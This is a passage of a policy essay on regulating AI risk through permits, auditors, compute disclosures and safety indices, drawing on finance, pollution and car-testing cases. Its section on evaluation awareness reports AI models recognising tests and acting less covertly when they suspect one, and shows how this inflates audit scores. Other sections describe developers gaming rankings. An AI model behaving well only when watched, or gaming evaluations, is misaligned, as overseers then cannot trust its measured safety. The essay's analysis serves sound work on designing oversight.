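Christoph sees loose caps and doubtful offsets as reasons to improve a permit market, and compares these problems to those of bank regulators, whose risk weights banks also try to game. The argument for imperfect prices has some force. Suppose labs would create 150 units of danger without any rules. A regulator caps them at 100 but lets them exceed the cap by using 30 outside credits, of which only 16 percent are real, about the share that Probst and colleagues found. Total danger is then about 125 units, still below 150.

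But the alternative could be lower than 150. The same cap without credits would have kept danger at 100, and ordinary safety rules might have kept it at 120. Christoph proposes using permits alongside evaluations and incident reports, so they wouldn't have to replace such rules. If a government relaxed its other rules because it trusted the market, an imperfect price could leave people worse off than no price.

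The argument also assumes there will be time to correct mistakes. The EU could tighten its carbon market after years of surplus because climate damage builds up gradually. A badly priced permit for a very dangerous AI system might lead to a catastrophe before anyone could revise the price. The case for imperfect pricing is therefore strongest for frequent, limited harms and for measures a regulator can adjust quickly.

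### Whether a price replaces a sense of duty

A price might also weaken the reasons people already have to be careful. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled at those six, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have started seeing the extra care as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff.

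Payment can have a similar effect. In a 1993 Swiss survey by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, about half of residents said they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, but only about a quarter said so when the question included compensation. That survey measured what people said they would do, and studies of blood donation, which measure behaviour, are less consistent. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim found that rewards attracted more donors to American Red Cross blood drives, although some of the extra donors came from other drives nearby.

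These studies are about individuals, and companies may respond differently. American power companies showed little sense of duty about sulphur that a price could displace, and a fine of $2,000 a ton was large enough to change their behaviour anyway. An AI lab depends more on the judgement of its staff, who may notice dangers that no test covers. If managers treat a permit as payment for the risk, an engineer may find it harder to persuade them to delay a release.

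A regulator could reduce this danger by keeping basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents, outside the market, so that no lab could pay to ignore them. The day-care experiment also suggests setting any charge high enough to influence labs from the start. Labs charged a small trial fee could conclude that taking risks costs little, and might go on believing it after the trial ended.

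## Choosing who measures and how they check

Caps, baselines and exchange rates all depend on somebody reporting accurate numbers. American power companies had monitors in their chimneys, but no instrument can measure how honest an AI model is or how well a developer guards it, so a regulator has to choose who will judge. A developer could grade itself, or hire an auditor as companies do for their accounts. Someone else could assign the auditor, or a public body could send its own staff. Governments have tried all four in finance and pollution control, and economists have measured how inaccurate some of the resulting numbers were.

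### Firms that grade themselves

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses. Riskier loans need more capital, and regulators set the amount using risk weights like those in Christoph's permit scheme. German banks used to take their weights from a fixed table. From 2007, an international agreement called Basel II let them estimate each borrower's chance of default with their own models, once a supervisor had approved the models. Under the formula for an ordinary business loan, reporting a 0.5 percent chance of default instead of 1 percent cuts the required capital by about a quarter.

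Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested these estimates against records of individual German loans. Banks switched to the new system one portfolio at a time, so the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own model and others under fixed weights. For loans under the models, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had predicted. These loans also defaulted more often than those under fixed weights, even though their risk weights were lower. Banks charged these borrowers more interest, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and didn't report it to the regulator. The underreporting was greater at banks that had more to gain from it.

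Supervisors had approved the models, so checking a firm's method in advance is a weak substitute for checking its results. In 2017 regulators agreed that a bank's risk-weighted total can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give, even if its own models produce a lower figure. This limits what a bank can gain from optimistic estimates, and a minimum weight would do the same for AI permits.

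AI developers already publish assessments of their own risks, and METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had based part of its argument on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the survey had little value as evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

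In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but says the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

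A self-report like this can mislead without anyone lying. "Less than 2" and "1.97" are both true, but if permits cost twice as much above 2, a regulator who had only the public figure, "less than 2", wouldn't know how close the company was to the threshold.

### Raters chosen by the people they rate

Before 2008, a bank that wanted to sell a bundle of mortgages to investors usually paid a rating agency to grade it. The bank chose the agency, and many investors could buy only highly rated securities. Moody's gave many mortgage securities its top grade, triple-A, in 2006. It eventually downgraded 83 percent of them, according to the US commission on the financial crisis.

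The fall in house prices and bad forecasting explain part of this, since an agency with no conflict of interest could have missed the crash too. But other evidence suggests that the way issuers chose their raters also mattered. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, which fits the idea that issuers had looked for the most lenient agency. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two further studies. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had better information than its published ratings reflected. The other study compared an agency paid by issuers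 with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed most where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

A developer that chooses its rater can get an inflated score even if every rater is honest, just as it can by retaking the honesty audit and reporting only its best result. Doubling the audit's typical error would double the gain from retaking it. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp argued similarly in 2009 that honest raters disagree more about assets that are harder to assess, so issuers of those assets gain more by shopping around for ratings. The same would apply to advanced AI models, which are very hard to assess.

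Requiring developers to publish every audit they commission would keep them from commissioning several and publishing only the most favorable. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general that issuers would pay for ratings upfront, so an agency no longer lost its fee by giving a bad grade. But it could still lose the next job, and neither mandatory publication nor upfront payment would stop a developer from choosing an auditor known to be lenient. The White House accord of September 2026 asks each AI company to have an outside auditor, but it doesn't solve this problem if the companies choose their own auditors.

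### An experiment with assigned auditors

The best evidence about who should pick the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants that might pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. A plant could pay as little as $200 to $300 for a report, less than it cost to take and analyse pollution samples, so some auditors presumably never took them.

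The written rules for auditors were strict, but the regulator considered the audit reports useless and gave them little more than a formal review. Every audit team needed certain qualifications and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence.

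Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work, while other plants reported paying an average of about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
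- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the worst quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, many of them only just within it, presumably because a barely compliant plant would attract less attention than a spotless one. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to file such a false reading. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reform changed how auditors behaved rather than just bringing in more honest ones.

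Pollution also fell at the plants in the new system. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from accurate numbers, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Rechecks do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to get hired. Higher pay does little if nobody checks the work, since a plant can pay a bribe on top of the fee. Assigning auditors at random doesn't help if the fee won't cover the sampling. They also found some evidence, though not from the randomized comparison, that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

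Gujarat already had certification, workload limits and rotation when auditors there were misreporting 29 percent of readings, so an AI regulator should be careful about copying only these easy parts.

### Public inspectors

A regulator could avoid the problem of choosing auditors by sending its own staff, as the Indian state of Gujarat did at first. The Gujarat High Court set up the private audits in 1996 because people thought official inspections had failed to enforce the pollution standards.

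More inspections might not have been enough either. In a separate experiment, Duflo and her co-authors had officials visit randomly chosen plants about twice as often as usual, and average pollution barely changed. Officials were already using their judgement to find the worst polluters, and most of the extra visits went to plants unlikely to face a serious penalty. This is an argument for letting inspectors follow their suspicions, with some random visits as a check.

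A public body also isn't measuring anything if it only approves the firm's own numbers, as the German supervisors did. But unlike a private auditor, it has the legal power to demand documents, enter a building, and punish a false statement, and it doesn't need the firm to hire it again.

### Tests that the subject can recognise

Even an independent auditor learns little if the subject behaves well only during the audit. In Gujarat, auditors scheduled their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its filters just for that day.

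From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced their pollution controls the rest of the time. The cars did well in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University then drove three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. The laboratory readings had been accurate, but they did not reflect how much the cars polluted in normal driving. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide turned out to have the software.

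Carmakers could also game the tests legally. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the West Virginia tests, compared official fuel use with what European drivers used on the road. In 2001 drivers used about 8 percent more than the official figure. By 2017 they used 39 percent more, mostly because manufacturers had become better at exploiting loose test rules. Official carbon dioxide emissions from the average new car fell by about 30 percent over those years. After correcting for the gap, the fall on the road was closer to 10 percent.

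The European Union introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017, and from 2021 it required new cars to record how much fuel they used. In the first results, petrol and diesel cars used about 20 percent more fuel than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids used about three and a half times their official figures, largely because people charged them less often than the test assumed, which a better laboratory procedure alone would not have revealed.

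### What evaluation awareness does to a score

AI models can also tell tests from ordinary use some of the time. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models real conversations mixed with material from 61 datasets, and asked which items were tests. Given one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly rate the test as more likely to be one 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Both the models and people recognised tests of agents carrying out tasks more easily than tests of chat, which is unfortunate because agents can do more damage.

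A model that recognises a test sometimes behaves differently. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly against its instructions. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered its written reasoning to make it more aware of being tested, covert actions became less common, and the reverse happened when they made it less aware. So recognising the tests accounted for some of the improvement, but not all of it.

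By 2026, evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was affecting assessments of the leading models. According to PulseAugur, METR's March review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer raised the concern that this awareness weakened the evidence. Of the four Claude models Kaplan compared in December, the one with the best audit score was also the most aware of being tested.

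The effect on a score is simple to work out. Let u be how often a model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and a the share of test questions that it recognises. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one, the audit will report a misbehaviour rate of

t = u(1 − a).

Suppose a model misbehaves on 10 percent of the questions it doesn't recognise as tests (u = 10 percent) and on none of those it does. If it recognises half the audit questions, the measured rate is 5 percent. If its successor recognises 90 percent of them and is otherwise no better, the measured rate falls to 1 percent. A regulator paying for lower misbehaviour would reward this fivefold reduction, even though the successor behaves no better outside the audit.

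A regulator who knew the share of test questions the model recognises, a, could estimate the true rate by dividing the audit result by 1 − a. But when a is close to 1, where the correction is largest, a small error in a changes the answer a lot. An audit result of 1 percent implies a true rate of 10 percent if the model recognises 90 percent of the questions, and 20 percent if it recognises 95 percent. Testers usually estimate a by counting how often the model mentions that it is being tested. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, which makes both the estimate of a and the corrected rate too low.

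Awareness can also make real behaviour better than the formula suggests. A model that wrongly suspects a test in a fifth of its real conversations would misbehave in 8 percent of all real conversations instead of 10 percent. A regulator can't rely much on this effect, because better models would presumably make that mistake less often.

The car industry's remedy was to measure on the road. A developer could likewise let an auditor sample records of what its model did for real users, with the users' names removed. For common failures such as flattery or false answers, a random sample would be hard to game and give a better basis for a credit than any laboratory test. It would reveal much less about how a model would behave if it had a chance to do something catastrophic, because ordinary users rarely give it one.

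### Logging every hour of computing

One attraction of measuring computing instead of behaviour is that a data centre can't recognise an inspection in this way. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a system of verified compute allocation disclosures. AI companies would regularly report how much of their computing they used for model improvement, safety research and customers, and outside auditors would verify the reports. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any agreement to slow AI would need these disclosures, even one that never mentioned computing, because a company could otherwise break the agreement on chips nobody was watching. Lifland would like governments to support the auditors.

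*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which the company logs every job that runs on its chips. For each job, the company records who started it, when it ran, what kind of chip it used, and how many hours of chip time it took. Depending on the job, the entry might also include the code and data, the model, or the conversation itself, unless the company has promised a customer not to keep it. For jobs that answer customers, the company also records whether the results are later used to train a model.

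The company then converts the hours to a common unit, since an hour on a new chip does more than an hour on an old one. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs by whether they could make AI more capable. Work that serves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities. This makes it harder to disguise capabilities research as safety work, but if capabilities work were limited, it would also discourage some useful safety research. Work on a technique that helped people understand models, and also made them more capable, would draw on the same allowance as a new training run.

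Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, its methods, and an estimate of its errors. In Dean and Larsen's example, 66 percent of a company's computing goes to improving capabilities. If the company agreed to slow down, that share would fall to 20 percent and most of the difference would go to customers.

Under the proposal, the company would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classified as harmless, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing each used. This check takes little effort and is fairly powerful. If a tenth of the computing classified as harmless was used to improve capabilities, a sample of 30 would include some of it 96 percent of the time. If the share was 2 percent, one report would include some of it 45 percent of the time, but a year of fortnightly reports almost certainly would. These odds assume that the company describes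 its projects truthfully and that the auditor can tell what they are for.

Lifland explains that an auditor must check both that the computing it can see goes where the company says and that there isn't any more that it can't see. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not work against a company under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that, with additional measures, an audit could limit the error to about 6 percent even under significant adversarial pressure. In a version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal. Nobody has yet tested the estimate on a company that was trying to cheat.

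If the 6 percent error is a share of all the company's computing, an auditor could easily confirm a cut from 66 percent to 20. But Larsen and Dean also discuss a cap of 15 percent, and a company could report 15 while really using 21, which is 40 percent more than the rules allow. The figures would be accurate enough for an agreement to slow down a lot, but too rough for a market in which companies traded one or two percentage points.

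A wrong label can also help a company without anyone deciding to cheat. Managers who have a limit to meet may stop arguing when a team calls its work safety research. Dean and Larsen want the reports to go through a channel that carries penalties for false statements, such as a company's legally required safety framework and eventually its financial accounts. They expect a chief executive who could be penalized for a false number to have staff check it much more carefully.

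### Full access and a redacted report

Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor its published figures on computing allocation. METR's work at the company in autumn 2026 was the first large attempt at such access. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had not yet reached any conclusion about the split.

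METR did complete the main part of its assessment, on whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

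Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by saying that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast the company's algorithms are improving, and details of what might slow it down. Readers can still see the published test scores, but on those alone METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the choices in the analysis. Anyone who accepts a figure of 2 is therefore largely trusting METR's judgement.

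Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. This is a decent argument, because if he is right, publishing them might have made the world less safe. But Anthropic, which benefits from the secrecy, also decided what to redact. In Brinsa's summary, METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence.

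METR's assessment still told the public that Anthropic's published August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", a finding quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). An outsider with good access but no right to publish the data can therefore correct a company's account of itself, provided people trust the outsider.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. It does use computing credits that they provide. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that a METR investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents used $400,000 of credits at OpenAI's expense. METR also disclosed that one member of its team evaluating Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without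 this conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR also needs companies to keep giving it access, which is a harder problem to solve. It acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. An AI evaluator that complains too much might lose the next set of data, much as an auditor in Gujarat who reported too much pollution lost the next fee. Paying the evaluator from a common pool wouldn't fix this, but a law giving it a right of access would.

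Anthropic had announced better terms in mid-October, about two weeks before METR finished this work. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company has begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), says six METR researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. It also says Anthropic can't veto what they publish, and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

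These terms are narrower than the ones that governed the November assessment, but a category like model architecture could still cover much of the evidence about why models are improving. Anthropic can also still end the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the US Congress should see the full November report and subpoena the company if necessary. That would let someone outside the company check the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

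An evaluator with excellent access can still be fooled. When METR released its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it cautioned that its practices at the time would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. So far Anthropic has invited METR to review its work without any money depending on the result, but a tradable credit would attach money to it.

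### Verifiers that the government assigns

In August 2026 ARI, the advocacy group behind the research tax credit, proposed a federal system that resembles the Gujarat reform. Under its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, government examiners would at first check every large AI developer, testing its models and inspecting its safety practices, because no healthy market of private verifiers exists. If enough competent private verifiers appeared, each developer would choose one for each kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the government would continue its own examinations.

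The government would assign verifiers only in a third phase. Each developer would then have two verifiers for each kind of risk, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. The verifier chosen by the developer would know that another was examining the same thing, so it would know that being lenient was risky.

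| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, in theory |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Researchers, at random | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Engineering colleges repeat 20 percent of readings |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic invites METR | Donors, with free computing from Anthropic | Nobody outside can check the redacted evidence |
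| ARI's third phase | The developer picks one and the government the other | Developers, through a fund that the regulator runs | The government repeats some examinations and inspects the verifiers' work |

ARI's scheme has no accuracy bonus, and adding one would be hard. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe ten days later. But two competent teams might honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and there may be no correct answer to check them against. A bonus for agreeing with the government could encourage verifiers to guess what the government thinks.

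Private verifiers would judge only whether a company follows its published safety framework, while the government would always decide whether the framework is good enough. This division is sensible for a tradable unit because the people who check the number don't also decide what it should be. The government would also permanently do some of the examinations itself so that it could recognize poor work by private verifiers. ARI expects the government to run short of staff to examine every company long before it runs short of expertise.

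The scheme would cover only developers that have spent at least $100 million in a year on training and have begun a training run of at least 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below that level, so a leading developer could conceivably stay outside the rules. But ARI wants the regulator to revise the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a measure of capability.

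The small number of AI developers and verifiers is a further difficulty. The Gujarat experiment had 34 to 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants, so the researchers could assign auditors at random and rank them against one another. The US has a handful of leading AI developers and few organisations able to assess them. ARI would limit the share of a verifier's income that can come from any one developer, but if there are only five developers, a verifier that works equally for all of them gets 20 percent of its income from each. The same few people may also move between verifiers and developers, though ARI would restrict this.

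California has started building the market by passing SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028, according to Stan. Certification will help keep out incompetent verifiers. But Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and the state's experience suggests settling who will choose the verifiers and who will repeat their work before any credits depend on their findings.

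## Combining measures into a published index

Even with good auditors, a regulator would have dozens of separate results for each company, and few customers, journalists or ministers would read them all. An index combines them into one score. The publisher chooses the indicators and scores each company on each one. There are no correct weights for the indicators, so the publisher also has to decide how much each one counts before adding up the results.

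### How weights change the ranking

Suppose three companies have scores out of 100 for testing, security and openness. One index weights these measures at 50, 30 and 20 percent. Another weights them at 20, 20 and 60 percent because its designers think outsiders must be able to check a company's claims.

| Company | Testing | Security | Openness | First index | Second index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
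| A | 80 | 70 | 30 | 67 | 48 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 90 | 50 | 70 |

The ranking reverses although no company has changed. With equal weights, A and B would tie at 60.

Weights also determine which improvements raise a score most. Under the second index, A could raise its openness from 30 to 80 by publishing more documents, which would add 30 points to its total and put it first with 78. A perfect security score would add only 6 points.

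Adding scores lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. The geometric mean, which Chen and colleagues used to score their AI agents, limits this. With equal weights, it gives company B 60, A 55 and C 52, so B ranks first because it has no weak spot.

### What the AI safety indices score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collects public evidence and sends companies a survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A to F in the domains they know best. Each expert decides how to weight the indicators within a domain, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral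 failed.

The choice of domains also affects the ranking. xAI came seventh, behind the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, mainly because it got an F for current harms and they each got a C-. Without that domain, the three would be roughly level. The average also hides large differences between a company's grades. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. OpenAI also got a D+ in that domain, and no company did better.

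Some of the indicators concern behaviour, such as how models do on safety benchmarks and how companies respond to serious incidents. A company can also earn credit for promises and paperwork, such as signing the European Union's code of practice or answering the institute's own survey.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. The index measures what companies disclose about topics such as training data, computing, risks and use, so a company that published an honest account of a dangerous model could outscore one that kept quiet about a safe model. A developer that lacks a piece of information can still earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that has it.

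*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper assessed only these documents. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from across the frameworks would score 54 percent.

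Stelling and colleagues score a firm commitment higher than a phrase like "we may consider", but they don't judge whether a promised process would work or whether the company follows it. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without the usual report on its testing. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, whereas the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead.

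| Index | Documents and promises | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies, signed pledges, survey answers | Benchmark results, testing, incidents, treatment of whistleblowers, military work |
| Wan and colleagues | Disclosures about how companies build, test and sell models | Only the act of disclosing |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of safety frameworks | None |

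Agreement between these indices is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for the safety framework domain of its index. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's study. SaferAI discloses this in the study, and the score may be fair, since people who know the criteria should be able to write a framework that meets them. But a company could also raise its score by hiring such people.

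### Whether companies changed more than their paperwork

Companies publish more when someone scores them. In 2024, those in the transparency index released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, Wan and colleagues sent each company its draft score and invited corrections. Final scores averaged almost 10 points higher than the drafts, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Eight of the 13 companies now disclose how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the US government they would protect their models found that 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

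Those disclosures help outsiders, but they don't show that any company improved its security. Companies can also stop cooperating. Fourteen companies prepared their own reports for the transparency index in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. The average score also fell, from 58 to just under 41, but the drop is hard to interpret because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and some of the others became stricter.

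The Future of Life Institute has had a similar experience with its survey. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. Five also responded in 2026, but xAI, which had taken part in earlier editions, declined.

Evidence of better conduct is much weaker. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Several companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but approaching American and European legal deadlines may explain this better than the index does. A company's whistleblowing policy can also differ greatly from its practice. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's policy as reasonable, but its reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that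 stopped someone from criticising it.

None of the three indices compares scored companies with similar unscored ones, so they can't show what the companies would have done without being scored. The evidence so far supports using an index to get information out of companies, but not paying them as if a higher score meant less danger.

### A chatbot ranking under pressure

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by users' votes. A user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the one they prefer. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns millions of these votes into scores, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent. Arena mainly measures which answers people like. But developers have used high rankings in their advertising, so Arena's history shows what can happen to a safety ranking once a good result is valuable.

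*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests and found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

The researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much luck could affect a score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

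Arena replied, correctly, that the identical models' scores were within the margin of error, but a developer that picks its best result benefits from this error. If each score has a 95 percent margin of 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users voted. The two figures are compatible because more votes mean smaller errors. Singh and colleagues had suggested a much larger effect based on a simulation, but Arena fairly objected that its size depended on how much they had assumed the versions would vary.

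Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test several versions, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. It also said that helping developers find their best model was good. This is reasonable if the best model on Arena is also the best in use, but developers can train models to win votes. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's admission that Meta had not made it clear enough that the version of Llama 4 it entered was customised to appeal to human voters. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response to the study avoided the question of cherry-picking.

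Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a score from private testing stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A developer that publishes a score early must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena also publishes a list of the models it retires. These rules address much of the luck and the kind of substitution Meta made. Singh and colleagues had called for Arena to publish every score and limit the number of versions, but developers can still test several versions privately and withdraw them.

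Arena now ranks safety too, with an Alignment Index that it launched in October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The index uses records of AI agents working for real users to measure failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. It measures behaviour more directly than a score for a policy document does. But if developers can privately test several versions against it, the winner's score will again be partly luck.

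Even a measure based on real use can reward the wrong thing. Until September 30, one of Arena's other scores for agents measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that made none earned nothing, so a permit price tied to this score would have favoured models that needed correcting. Arena then changed the formula to count every turn it could judge.

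### The end of Doing Business

Governments have gamed rankings too. From 2003, the World Bank's Doing Business report measured how easy each country made it to run a company. It later added a ranking, which eventually covered 190 economies. The ranking had no legal force, but governments cared about it a great deal. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered officials to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in 2019 that being ranked led governments to change their regulations.

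But the report relied heavily on laws and on experts' estimates for a hypothetical standard company. In 2015 Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared its figures with what real companies said about things like getting a construction permit. They found little relation between the two, so a government could climb the ranking without making much difference to most businesses.

Changes in method also moved countries up and down the ranking. Chile's position fell under one president and rose under another. Researchers at the Center for Global Development found that the Bank's revisions to its method explained most of the movement. In 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile.

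The more serious problem was inside the Bank. In 2017 a draft ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before, while the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. Staff changed China's data on three topics, and the published report ranked it 78th again. An investigation by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in 2021 that senior leaders had pressured the staff. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time of the changes, denied this. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in a later edition. The Bank had been selling advice to governments that wanted to improve their scores, including Saudi Arabia's.

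The World Bank ended its Doing Business report in September 2021. Its replacement, Business Ready, scores a country's rules separately from how they work in practice, and doesn't combine the scores into an overall ranking. An AI safety index could likewise score companies' promises separately from their behaviour. A company with an excellent framework and a poor safety record would then get two very different scores instead of one average.

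### The case for publishing anyway

An index needs no new law and costs little compared with inspecting companies. The Future of Life Institute's experts volunteered their time. The transparency index took a team a year, but AI agents are already making such work cheaper. An agent missed less of the relevant information than people did for five of the six companies that Wan and colleagues researched themselves, though people still had to check its findings.

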